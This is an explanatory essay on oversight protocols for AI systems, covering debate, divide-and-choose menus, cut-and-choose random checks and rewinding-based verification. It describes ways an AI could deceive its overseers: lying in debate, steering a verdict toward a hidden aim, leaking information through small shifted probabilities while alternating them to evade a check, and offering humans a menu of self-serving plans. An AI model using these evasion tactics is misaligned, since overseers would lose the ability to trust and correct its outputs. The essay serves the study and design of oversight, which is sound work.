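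For a lying Alice, the order of quantifiers is now ∀A ∃B. The proof takes Alice's strategy as given and builds a Bob to match it by correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and doesn't need vastly more computation than Alice. Von Neumann's theorem can reverse the order in a finite zero-sum game if the condition also holds when Alice mixes her strategies, but it doesn't give a way to find the mixture Bob needs.

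The paper then proves that, if Alice can find good arguments for almost all questions, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she moves first. Here ε is a small number that sets how close to perfect the conditions must be. In such an equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays his best reply to it. The game is zero-sum, so Bob's best reply is the one that is worst for Alice, and the best she can do is to choose the strategy that achieves

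max_A min_B V,

with V averaged over questions. This is the maximin formula. So the prediction that Alice will be honest applies to an Alice who plays maximin, or who expects Bob to adapt fully to whatever she does. If she thinks that Bob is still playing the strategy he learned against an earlier opponent, she may do better with a lie that he hasn't learned to handle.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If ε is 1%, Alice could be wrong on almost 5% of questions, and the theorem doesn't limit which ones. She could be wrong on every question about one sensitive subject if such questions were rare enough.

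Honest arguments also have to be stable, meaning that if each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most e, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρe. A 2026 revision of the paper corrected the original definition of stability, which had led to an error in the main theorem. Debaters don't benefit from lying even when arguments are unstable, but an honest Alice can lose if her only argument is unstable.

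Barnes made this objection in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Barnes argued that the difficulty had always been to tell true arguments that are long and fragile from similar false ones, and that a protocol that rejects both doesn't solve the original examples. In the same discussion, Irving acknowledged that the result also depends on Bob knowing roughly what Alice knows. A much stronger Alice could steer the debate in ways Bob couldn't defend against.

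### The majority-vote example

In October 2026, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published a protocol that restores the order ∃B ∀A and covers each question separately. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* explains it with an example. Alice wants to defend a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept it if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Each sub-claim is that one of these papers is sound and supports the assumption.

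Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 of them, or 2/3, support her. If the main claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 sub-claims are lies. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and it is a lie with probability at least 17/66, or just over 1/4. For any large number of papers, the same reasoning gives

(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

A random check can catch a lie even if Bob doesn't know which papers are bad. But if Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, one lie can create a false majority, and a random check might find it only one time in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right.

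To measure this sensitivity for any way of combining sub-claims, we look for sets of answers that would change the conclusion if we flipped all the answers in the set. Such a set is called a sensitive block. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

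ρ = min Σᵢ tᵢ, with Σᵢ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive block.

If Alice claims 66 supporters among 99 papers, a block has to include at least 17 of them to overturn the majority. Bob can give each supporter a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If two-thirds of the papers are still claimed as supporters, the total approaches 4 as the number of papers grows. If Alice claims only 50 supporters out of 99, each one is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. A proof that needs all 99 of its steps has a sensitivity of 99.

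Bob picks each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's main claim is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would change the conclusion. The weights tᵢ in this block add up to at least 1, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend that answer by splitting it into further sub-claims, and Bob picks again. After d levels, a human judges the last sub-claim.

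The designers set a limit on sensitivity, which we can also call ρ, and the guarantee for each question is:

- If Alice's answer is right, ∃A ∀B: Alice wins with probability 1, provided she can find an argument within the limit and answer its sub-claims.
- If Alice's answer is wrong, ∃B ∀A: Alice loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a single debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. That is a weak deterrent, but the designers can repeat the debate and reject the answer if Alice loses even once. About 300 debates catch a lie with probability 99%. If the argument has 99 branches at each of its three levels, checking every small claim at the bottom would instead take almost a million human judgments. Each extra level multiplies the number of debates needed by ρ.

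No other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers that it can query but not look inside. However a checker spreads its queries over the small claims at the bottom, there is some set of claims that it rarely examines, and changing the human answers to them would reverse the correct conclusion, usually without the checker detecting it. In the example with ρ = 4 and d = 3, if the argument is that sensitive at every step, a checker that errs at most 1% of the time needs at least 63 human judgments. This lower bound holds even if the checker has access to the whole argument and help from an honest Bob. Some proofs with a single prover avoid such limits by letting the checker inspect the code that produces the answers, but nobody has the code for human judgment.

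### What dominance settles and what it leaves open

If Alice has a robust argument for the truth, she is sure to win by being honest, as in the prime-counting game. Honesty is then a best response to any belief about Bob, so we don't need to assume that she plays maximin. Liking risk doesn't change this if she cares only about winning, because no outcome is better for her than a win. If there is any chance that Bob follows the protocol, honesty is strictly better than lying.

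In a single debate, following the protocol guarantees Bob only a minimum payoff, and he can do better if he happens to know which paper is bad, because he can pick it and catch Alice. After enough repetitions, the prescribed strategy exposes a lie almost every time, so no other strategy can do noticeably better and it is very nearly dominant.

Alice's incentive to be honest also depends on having a robust argument. Suppose 51 of the 99 papers support her. Her claim is true, but flipping any two of the 51 would overturn it, which gives a sensitivity of 25.5. If the limit is 4 and she has no other argument, she loses by being honest. If she claims 66 supporters instead, she passes the sensitivity check, and Bob's random pick misses her 15 lies 77% of the time. In a single debate, she does better by lying about the evidence for a true conclusion. Repeated debates would expose her lies, but she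 would still lose by being honest.

The theorem also doesn't determine what a debater does when it has to defend the wrong side. Alice chooses her own answer in this protocol, but Bob has to dispute it even when she is right. If she argues honestly, he loses whatever he does. All his strategies, including conceding and dragging out the debate, then have the same payoff, so they are all best responses. Neither maximin nor any belief about Alice gives him a reason to be honest.

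The same problem arises for Alice if the designers assign her a false answer, as experimenters often do. In a single debate she has a reason to lie about the sub-claims, because honest answers would contradict her claim and she would lose immediately. With enough repetitions, she is almost sure to lose whether or not she lies. So even when the judge is guaranteed to reject a false claim, the debater making it can still lie a great deal.

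### Second aims within a correct verdict

Holland and colleagues showed that a debater in doubly-efficient debate can pursue a hidden aim while still winning. Such an aim can also affect which true arguments Alice chooses. In one of their examples, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice wins by showing that it is, but the evidence she selects also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage, which wasn't part of the question.

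They measure such side effects with mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Q be the hidden fact, X the question, and T the part of the debate that the judge sees. The measure is

I(Q; T | X),

or how much the judge could learn about Q from the debate beyond what the question already reveals. It is zero if the debate carries no information about Q. If Q is a yes-or-no fact and both answers are equally likely beforehand, it can be at most one bit.

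Holland and colleagues analyse a strategy in which Alice shifts every probability she reports by a small amount Δ, upwards if Q is true and downwards if it is false. When Δ is small enough, an honest Bob has no grounds to object, and the shift changes Alice's chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points. But over n rounds, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²n until it approaches the maximum, so if Alice halves the shift, she needs about four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount.

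This shows that an attack is possible more than that it is practical. With the paper's constants, the proof guarantees that winning is safe only for shifts below 1/2400. With shifts that small, revealing most of a yes-or-no fact would take a few million rounds if each step is close to a coin flip. Alice might be able to use larger shifts than the proof covers, and choosing between whole arguments, as in the bridge example, could reveal far more at once.

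A partial remedy is to let Bob object when Alice's reports are shifted in the same direction over many rounds, even if each report is acceptable by itself. Checking 100 rounds together can detect a shift about ten times smaller than checking one round can. With this check, Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time if she defends a true claim without shifting her reports, and at most 1/150 of the time if she uses a large enough constant shift. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in the check's average, so she might evade it by alternating the direction of her shifts in a pattern that her intended reader knows.

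Making honesty dominant doesn't remove this freedom. In the block-sensitivity protocol, Alice still chooses how to split each claim, so she can pursue a second aim when choosing among honest arguments that all win. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 proposal by Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, would add a zero-sum game designed so that, at equilibrium, an AI doesn't exploit its choice among correct solutions. Using it to predict an AI's behavior would again require assuming that the AI plays the equilibrium.

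## Divide and choose: when the AI sets the options

Debate asks a human to judge an AI's claims. Another way to keep a human in charge is to have the AI prepare a few options and let the human pick one. The best-known guarantee for an arrangement like this is thousands of years old. In divide and choose, or "I cut, you choose", one person splits something into two parts, the other takes whichever part they prefer, and the first person keeps the rest. Abraham and Lot divided the land of Canaan this way in Genesis. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a similar rule: a developed country that wants to mine the seabed must propose two areas of about equal value, and an international authority picks one to reserve for developing countries. (In cryptography, "cut-and-choose" means something else, a check in which one party inspects a random sample.)

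### The chooser's floor and the cutter's even cut

In the usual example, one player cuts a cake in two and the other chooses a piece. If the chooser thinks one piece holds a fraction v of the cake's value, the other holds 1 − v, and the two fractions can't both be below 1/2. The chooser therefore gets at least half by its own valuation if it takes the piece it prefers, however the cutter behaves. Taking that piece is a dominant strategy in a single round, so this guarantee doesn't require either player to play maximin.

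Predicting the cut takes more. Let c be the fraction of the value that one piece holds for the cutter. A cutter who has no idea which piece the chooser will take can count only on the smaller of c and 1 − c, and

max min(c, 1 − c) = 1/2,

which only an even cut achieves. Brams, Jones and Klamler (2007), in *Better Ways to Cut a Cake*, give the example of a cake whose left half is vanilla and whose right half is chocolate. The cutter likes vanilla twice as much, so the even cut is three-eighths of the way along, inside the vanilla. If the chooser likes both flavours equally, it takes the right-hand piece and gets 5/8 of the value as it sees it, while the cutter gets exactly 1/2.

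Brams and colleagues base this prediction on an explicit postulate that people never risk getting less than their maximin piece for the chance of a better one. Tamuz, Vardi and Ziani (2018), in *Non-Exploitable Protocols for Repeated Cake Cutting*, call maximin the standard assumption of the cake-cutting literature.

### A cutter who knows the chooser

Suppose a cake weighs 100 grams and all its chocolate is in 20 of those grams. The cutter cares only about weight and the chooser only about chocolate. If the cutter knows this, it can offer the following pieces.

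| | Weight | Share of the chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Small piece | 10.2 g | 51% |
| Large piece | 89.8 g | 49% |

The chooser takes the small piece and gets 51% of what it cares about, so it still receives its guaranteed minimum. But the cutter gets 89.8 grams instead of the 50 it would have gotten from an even cut.

A maximin cutter would make this cut too if it were certain of the chooser's tastes, because its worst case would then be 89.8 grams. The even cut therefore depends on ignorance as well as on maximin. If the cutter has some doubt, its decision rule matters. Let P be the probability that the chooser takes the piece the cutter wants, and c that piece's value to the cutter. The cutter's expected share is

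1/2 + (1/2 − P)(2c − 1),

which beats an even cut whenever P is below 1/2. With a 10% chance of losing the large piece, the cutter still expects about 82 grams. A maximin cutter would go back to 50 grams if it thought there was any chance at all.

The cutter's advantage comes from the difference between its tastes and the chooser's. If both value every part of the cake alike, the chooser always takes the better piece, so a cutter that expects this cuts evenly whatever its attitude to risk.

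In debate, designers could sometimes change the rules to make honesty dominant, which removed the need for the maximin assumption. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, cite an earlier proof by Tao that no deterministic division procedure can make truthfulness dominant and also guarantee each person a fair share, even with two people. They call a manipulation safe if it never leaves you worse off than telling the truth would. They propose a weaker standard than dominance, which counts how many other participants you would have to know about before a safe and profitable manipulation exists. The best fair procedures for n people require you to know about all n − 1 others, which is only one person when an AI divides with a human.

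### When dividing beats choosing

*Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2022), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, compares the roles of divider and chooser when both players maximise their expected value. If the divider knows the chooser's preferences, dividing is much better. The divider ranks the goods by how much it values each one relative to the chooser, then puts just enough of the lowest-ranked goods in one pile to make the chooser take it.

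When preferences are private, the answer depends on the number of goods. The table shows the average value each player receives per good if both players' values for each good are random numbers between 0 and 1. Half of everything would be worth 0.25 per good.

| Number of goods | Divider | Chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.264 | 0.381 |
| Very many | 0.375 | 0.25 |

With two goods, the divider can't tell which pile the chooser will like, so it has to divide cautiously. With many goods, the chooser's likes and dislikes average out, and the chooser will almost always prefer a slightly bigger pile of the divider's least favourite goods. With 100 goods, the divider typically puts its 45 favourites in one pile and the other 55 in the other, and the chooser takes the 45 only 4% of the time. In a simulation with less varied values, dividing became the better role at around 15 goods. With enough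 separate goods, a divider can therefore get well over half the value, by its own valuation, without knowing anything about this particular chooser.

Maximin is a much more extreme attitude than ordinary risk aversion, which isn't enough to make the divider cut evenly. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that, if the goods are divisible, a risk-averse divider runs no greater risk of losing its preferred pile than a risk-neutral one. In their example with ten goods, the risk-averse divider split more of the goods between the piles, and did so more evenly, but still left one good whole.

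### Learning from past choices

A cutter who doesn't know the chooser's preferences can learn about them by watching earlier choices. Tamuz and colleagues describe a chooser who faces a new cutter every day, always with the same kind of cake. On the first day the cutter cuts down the middle and the chooser takes the left half. If the next cutter prefers the right half, it can cut in the same place and be sure of getting more than half the cake by its own valuation.

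A single cutter can do this systematically. If the chooser always takes its favourite piece, each choice shows which side of the cut the chooser's own halfway point is on. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the cutter can close in on that point by binary search. Over T rounds, the cutter's total loss compared with knowing the point from the start grows only as fast as log T. The chooser gets barely more than half in nearly every round.

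Tamuz and colleagues would prevent this by forcing some of the cuts, so that the cutter can never be certain which piece the chooser will take. A maximin cutter then returns to the even cut. But a cutter that acts on probabilities may still cut unevenly if it can guess well which piece the chooser will take, so this remedy relies on maximin as much as the original procedure did.

The chooser can also defend itself by sometimes taking the piece it likes less. Brânzei and colleagues prove that the chooser has a strategy that holds any cutter's average to about half in the long run and guarantees the chooser an average of at least 1/2 − 1/√T over T rounds. That is 40% over 100 rounds and 49% over 10,000. The guarantee holds whatever cuts the cutter makes, because the chooser, rather than the cutter, plans for the worst case.

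More complicated divisions let the cutter gain more but make it harder to learn the chooser's preferences. With two cuts, a cutter who likes the ends of the cake can offer the middle and keep both ends. Brânzei and Phillips (2026), in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, show that when the number of cuts is fixed at two or more, the cutter's total loss while learning grows roughly as √T. If the cutter can divide the cake in any way, the loss can grow almost in proportion to T, even against a chooser who always takes its favourite piece.

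### How people cut

Laboratory subjects don't cut like maximin players. Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, had 133 people cut a cake worth 120 points to them, seven times in a row. The chooser was a program that always took the piece it preferred, although the subjects didn't know this. An even cut guaranteed the cutter 60 points, and the researchers suggested cutting evenly.

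Subjects averaged 68 points in the first round, before they could have learned anything about the chooser, and 82 by the fifth. The researchers then revealed the chooser's preferences, and the average reached 89 in the last round. A maximin cutter without that information would have scored 60 every time. The scores show that many people gambled, but not that gambling is usually wise, because the researchers had picked preferences for which strategic cutting earned high scores.

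The subjects didn't gamble very carefully. If the chooser has just taken the right-hand piece, moving the cut to the left can only shrink the cutter's piece. About 39% of cuts after the first round were mistakes of this kind, and only 24% of subjects never made one. Some subjects seem to have followed simple habits that neither maximin nor expected-value reasoning would predict, such as repeating a shift that had worked before.

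### When an AI drafts the options

The guarantee still holds if the AI, or whoever it acts for, actually keeps what the human rejects. Business partners who split up sometimes use a buy-sell agreement, in which one partner divides the assets into two packages and the other picks one. If an AI divides the assets for one partner, the other still gets at least half by their own valuation.

Most AI-drafted options are not like this. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that people hand complex tasks to what he calls "open agencies", in which generative models draft varied plans, separate critics help people select one, and other systems carry it out in limited steps. His argument relies on separating these roles, not on divide and choose, and the models that draft the plans need not prefer one plan to another. But suppose that one of them does, and that it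 alone decides which options the human gets. Here is how the human and the AI might each value three plans, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Value to the human | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A (offered) | 10 | 95 |
| Plan B (offered) | 5 | 95 |
| Plan C (not offered) | 90 | 40 |

The human picks plan A and gets 10. The chooser no longer has a guaranteed minimum, because that guarantee depended on the two pieces adding up to the whole cake, and the values of plans A and B don't have to add up to any fixed total.

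The AI's reason to be fair has gone too. A cutter gets the rejected piece, so making one piece better for itself makes the other worse. An AI that drafts plans doesn't have to live with the rejected one. If it values plan x at a(x), its maximin problem is

max min(a(x), a(y)),

where it can choose x and y separately. The solution is to offer its favourite plan alongside another that it likes just as much, or a near copy. So maximin, which makes a cutter fair, makes this AI fill the menu with plans that suit itself. The chooser's defence in repeated play doesn't transfer either, because no choice from such a menu costs the AI anything.

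Letting the human reject every option restores a guaranteed minimum, equal to what the status quo is worth to them. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser compare divide and choose with take-it-or-leave-it offers, such as a university's job offer to a candidate, and expect much of their analysis to apply. If the status quo is worth 40 to the human, they will reject both plan A and plan B. But an AI that knows this figure can offer a plan worth 41 and keep the rest of the benefit for itself. If it doesn't know the figure, maximin helps again, because an AI that wants to avoid rejection has to offer a plan that every human it considers possible would accept, provided it prefers some such plan to the status quo.

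Designers can also partly limit the AI's control over which options the human gets. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system in which an AI scores every available action and a fixed rule decides which ones the human sees. The rule adds a small random boost to every score except the best, then keeps all the actions within a distance ε of the best. The human can take any action at ε = 1 but, if the boosts are small enough, only the AI's top choice at ε = 0. For values in between, the rule may remove the human's best option if the AI has scored it badly, so the human's guaranteed minimum outcome still depends on the AI's scores.

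All of these floors depend on the human's own valuation, which may be wrong. Suppose a human dividing a cake with an AI can misjudge a piece's share of the value by up to e. They might then take a piece that looks like half but is worth only 1/2 − e. When the options are plans that the AI describes itself, the AI can influence how large e is. Drexler would have independent critics compare the plans and would treat a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. This helps if the critics don't share the drafting model's aims, but Drexler's design allows one capable model to fill every role.

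## Cut-and-choose checks: commit first, inspect at random

An AI that drafts a menu of plans loses nothing when the human rejects one, so letting the human choose gives it little reason to be fair. If the AI's work consists of many separate pieces, a person can instead have the AI commit to all of them, then inspect a few at random, so the AI can't predict which, and use the rest only if those pass. Cryptographers call this cut-and-choose. According to the Encyclopedia of Cryptography and Security's *Cut-and-choose protocol* (2005), the first example was a 1977 protocol by Michael Rabin in which one party convinces another that a number is the product of two primes of a particular kind.

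### The escape probability

Suppose an AI has translated 20 documents and a reviewer has time to check 10 of them. The general procedure is:

1. The prover fixes n items.
2. The verifier opens k of them, chosen at random.
3. If the verifier finds a bad item, it rejects everything. Otherwise it uses the n − k items it didn't open.

If m items are bad, they all escape only if the verifier's k picks all come from the n − m good ones. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k items from n. These choices are equally likely, and C(n − m, k) of them avoid every bad item, so

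P(all m escape) = C(n − m, k) / C(n, k).

For one bad translation among 20, this is 92,378/184,756, or exactly 1/2. The chance falls quickly as the number of bad items grows.

| Bad items among 20 | Chance that all escape if the verifier opens 10 | What they can do to the other 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Spoil one item |
| 3 | 10.5% | Spoil three items |
| 5 | 1.6% | Tie a majority vote |
| 10 | 0.0005% | Spoil every item |

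So the check works best when a few bad items do little harm, and cryptographers design their protocols accordingly. In the classic application, two parties compute a joint result from private data. The first party prepares many encrypted copies of the same program, and the second opens some to check them and runs the rest. Lindell (2015), in *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries*, explains why earlier protocols then took the majority answer. If the second party instead stopped as soon as two copies disagreed, the first could build one copy that gives nonsense only when the second party's data begin with a 0. The first party would then learn that digit by seeing whether the second stopped.

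In Lindell's protocol, if the copies disagree, a second, smaller computation reveals the cheat's private data to the second party, who works out the right answer without showing that anything went wrong. The cheat succeeds only if every copy the second party runs is bad and every copy the second party opens is good. If the second party tosses a coin for each of s copies to decide whether to open it, the chance of this is 2⁻ˢ. Forty copies limit the chance of successful cheating to about one in a trillion, whereas the majority rule needed at least 125 copies.

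### Why the prover must commit first

The formula assumes that the verifier's picks are independent of which items are bad. If the AI knew which 10 translations the reviewer would read, it could do those carefully and the rest carelessly, and the reviewer would miss every bad one. The AI therefore has to commit to its work before the verifier picks.

The AI can commit by handing everything over, but if there is too much to send, or some of it must stay private, it can send a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole list. A hash tree also lets it prove later that a particular entry was on the list. *PrivaDE* (2025) applies this to machine learning. The prover commits to a model's parameters, its inputs and the output of every layer, and the verifier then picks a random subset of inputs and layers to check. A hash commits the prover to one list only if the prover can't find two lists with the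 same fingerprint. This assumes a limit on the prover's computing power, whatever its motives.

It also helps to hide how many items the verifier will open. If the prover knows that the verifier will run 10 copies and take the majority answer, it can make exactly five bad ones. *The Cut-and-Choose Game and Its Application to Cryptographic Protocols* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2016) treats the check as a zero-sum game in which the verifier chooses this number at random. The goal is to find the strategy that takes the least work while keeping the chance of successful cheating below a fixed limit, however many copies are bad. The verifier therefore plans for the worst case, and the prover can choose however it likes. In one of the paper's solutions, running a copy takes 100 times as much work as checking one, and the limit is 2⁻⁴⁰. The prover makes 514 copies, and about 95% of the time the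 verifier runs 13 of them and checks the rest.

### Detection and deterrence

The escape probability comes entirely from the verifier's random picks, so it is the same for a cautious AI and a reckless one. But an AI with much to gain and little to lose may cheat even if the verifier catches cheating half the time, and the penalty needed to deter it depends on its attitude to risk.

Assuming the AI plays maximin doesn't help much here. In debate, a maximin AI assumes the worst about its opponent's strategy but averages over chance. In a random check, the verifier's strategy is public and the only uncertainty is chance, so such an AI compares expected payoffs like any other. An AI that also assumed the worst about chance would expect the verifier to open the one bad item every time. It would not cheat if getting caught was its worst outcome, however unlikely that was.

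Cryptographers usually design for one of two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages. A malicious adversary may do anything, and designers assume nothing about what it wants. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, introduced an intermediate kind, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. They had in mind candidates for president of a country club, as well as companies and institutions for which getting caught would be too embarrassing.

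The deterrence factor measures how well the honest parties are protected. If an adversary's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least p times this factor. The requirement scales with p because an adversary might cheat only occasionally. If it cheats in only 1% of runs, nobody can catch it in half of all runs, but with a factor of 1/2 the honest parties will catch it in at least 0.5% of all runs.

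Their own protocol opens all but one of the encrypted copies, so by the escape formula, one bad copy among three escapes with probability 1/3. A second safeguard, against tampering with the other party's inputs, is also imperfect and lowers the overall deterrence factor to 1/2. Using ten copies and strengthening the second safeguard to match raises the factor to about 0.9.

The theorem covers every adversary, not only covert ones, so it applies even to one that doesn't mind getting caught. With a factor of 1/2, such an adversary could cheat every time and get away with it up to half the time. The expectation that a covert adversary will hold back motivates the definition, but the proof doesn't rely on it. Aumann and Lindell acknowledge that adversaries may weigh the risk of getting caught against the benefits of cheating.

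In the strongest of the paper's three definitions, a cheat who gets caught learns nothing about the other party's data. The weaker version lets a caught cheat keep what it learned, which the paper compares to letting bank robbers keep the money. This suggests that people should finish the check before they use any of an AI's output.

Moderate deterrence can take relatively few computing resources. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) describes a protocol that catches cheating with probability 1/4 and uses roughly twice the resources of one without this protection, provided most participants are honest. An AI that cheated in ten such runs would be caught at least once with probability 94%, but it might do serious harm before it was caught.

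If the chance that a wrong answer escapes detection is small enough, designers don't need to predict whether the AI will cheat. If that chance is 2⁻⁴⁰ per answer, an AI not deterred by rejection could submit a million wrong answers, and the chance that any got through would be about one in a million.

### One untrusted AI and a robust computation

A computation that depends on human judgment is harder to check, because people can't reconsider thousands of judgments for every check. Debate uses a second AI to find the judgments worth checking. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this requires two AIs of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. Their method uses a single prover and doesn't require trusting it.

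This can't work for every computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no short proof system covers all computations that consult a random oracle, even if the prover and verifier can interact and the prover's computing power is limited. If the output depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check every one.

Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. One answer can determine what the computation asks next, so a single change could alter many later questions. For this reason, an answer counts as wrong only if it differs from the oracle's answer to the question actually asked at that point.

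In their simplest protocol:

1. The AI runs the computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends a hash of the list.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list with this hash, and that the answers on the list lead to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks positions at random, and the AI reveals the entries there.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

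If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers on the list must be wrong too. Each random pick finds a wrong one with probability above ε, so t picks miss them all with probability at most

(1 − ε)ᵗ ≤ e^(−εt).

The number of picks needed depends on ε and on how sure the verifier wants to be, but not on the length of the list.

In the earlier example, the question is whether most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption. If only 33 do, the AI has to falsify 17 answers to report a majority. The escape formula gives a verifier who checks 12 papers about a 9% chance of missing all 17, and one who checks 30 about a 0.1% chance. If 49 papers support the assumption, however, a single false answer creates a majority, and a verifier who checks 30 papers misses it 70% of the time.

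Step 2 relies on cryptography, so a prover with enough computing power could defeat it. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that hold against a prover with unlimited computing power, but these need many more rounds of interaction and more work from the verifier.

They argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgment, because people make mistakes and an output that a few mistakes could reverse isn't very meaningful. Where a computation isn't robust, they suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

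This works for votes and averages, but it fits the paper's opening example badly. In that example, an AI writes a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and one is bad. The AI has to falsify only one answer, and the verifier must check 834 passages to find it with probability 5/6. Asking 100 people about each passage protects the output from human error, but it doesn't reduce the checking, because it adds true answers as fast as it adds the false ones that the AI needs. The AI then has to falsify about 50 answers out of 100,000, and finding one of those with the same probability takes about 3,600 judgments, more than the 1,000 needed for one person to judge every passage.

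### Restoring the AI to a saved state

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, replace the hash with rewinding. The verifier saves the AI's state and restores it before each question, which it can do only if it controls the computer running the AI.

Without a commitment, an AI could adjust its answers as it learned what the verifier was comparing. If the verifier restores the same saved state before each question, the AI answers each one as though it were the first, much like one of several witnesses who can't talk to each other. The saved state then determines its answer to any possible question, so the answers are fixed even if nobody writes them down.

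In outline, the protocol works as follows.

1. The AI runs the computation and records every oracle answer and intermediate result. It stores the record in an error-correcting code, in which any two different records differ in many places.
2. The verifier saves the AI's state.
3. By reading a few random places in the coded record, the verifier checks that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. It restores the saved state before each reading.
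4. It picks (ln 6)/ε of the oracle answers at random, rounded up, and puts the same questions to the oracle itself.
5. It accepts the output if everything agrees.

If the output is wrong, step 4 misses every wrong answer with probability at most e^(−ln 6), or 1/6. Checking the coded record and reading the chosen answers from it can each go wrong with probability at most 1/12. The total error is therefore at most

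1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/3.

If ε is 10%, one run takes 18 oracle queries. The verifier can lower the error probability by restoring the AI to its initial state and rerunning the protocol with new random picks. After 26 runs, a wrong output gets through with probability at most 3⁻²⁶, which is below 2⁻⁴⁰. In general, reaching an error probability of 2^(−σ) takes a number of runs proportional to σ.

These bounds hold whatever the AI's goals and computing power. A correct output with an honest record always passes, so an AI whose only goal is acceptance can't do better than honesty. Honesty is also a dominant strategy in block-sensitivity debate, but here the AI has no opponent to underestimate. An AI that preferred a particular wrong output might still risk submitting it, and the verifier would catch it with the same probability as any other cheat.

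Guan and colleagues tested the efficiency of their protocol on handwritten digits. Their oracle was a six-pixel classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate paper. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checks whether most of its answers match a given digit. They ran this on 50 images, with between 256 and about 67 million sets of pixels per image, and limited the error to 2⁻⁴⁰ in a single run.

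| Sets of pixels | Oracle queries by the verifier (median) | Verifier's time compared with running the computation directly |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| About 1 million | 76 | 4 times as long |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The number of queries barely changes because ε stays at about 0.3 however many sets of pixels there are. At the largest size, the computation makes 840,000 times as many queries as the verifier. The prover takes about 60 times as long as running the computation directly, but this probably makes the protocol look worse than it would in practice, because the oracle's answers came from a stored table. If each answer took a person several minutes, the number of queries would matter far more than the prover's extra arithmetic.

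The experiment doesn't show that the method is useful for real oversight. Guan and colleagues chose images for which the computation was fairly robust, and they point out that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority from about as many queries without a prover. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, but they haven't tested it on such a computation. The protocol also doesn't count the work of saving and restoring the AI, although each restoration of a real model requires copying its state.

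Avoiding hashes has other advantages. In a second experiment, on an ordinary computation with no oracle, the prover ran about twice as fast as the prover in a leading hash-based system. A prover in that kind of system can retry in private until it gets random checks it can pass, so the designers need a much larger safety margin. When the verifier restores the prover instead, the prover gets one attempt per run, and the verifier sees it. Guan and colleagues also question whether it is prudent to base oversight on unproven cryptographic assumptions while AI is bringing them under more scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026 against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

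### Single items, blind spots and outside memory

Random sampling fails when an output depends on a single item, but for ordinary calculations an error-correcting code can solve this problem. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check in which the prover commits to a neural network's calculations and the verifier follows one random path through them. If a cheating prover alters one node in a layer of 10,000, a single path finds it with probability at most 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 independent paths find it less than 10% of the time. An error-correcting code spreads each error over many places, so a few random readings can detect it. Guan and colleagues' protocol uses such a code, which is why it doesn't need the AI's own calculations to be robust.

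The code can't do the same for the oracle's answers. It can commit the AI to a claim about what people would say, but only asking them shows whether the claim is true. Oracles with a special algebraic structure are an exception. Chen and colleagues prove that a single query is enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere. Nobody has shown that human judgment has such a structure.

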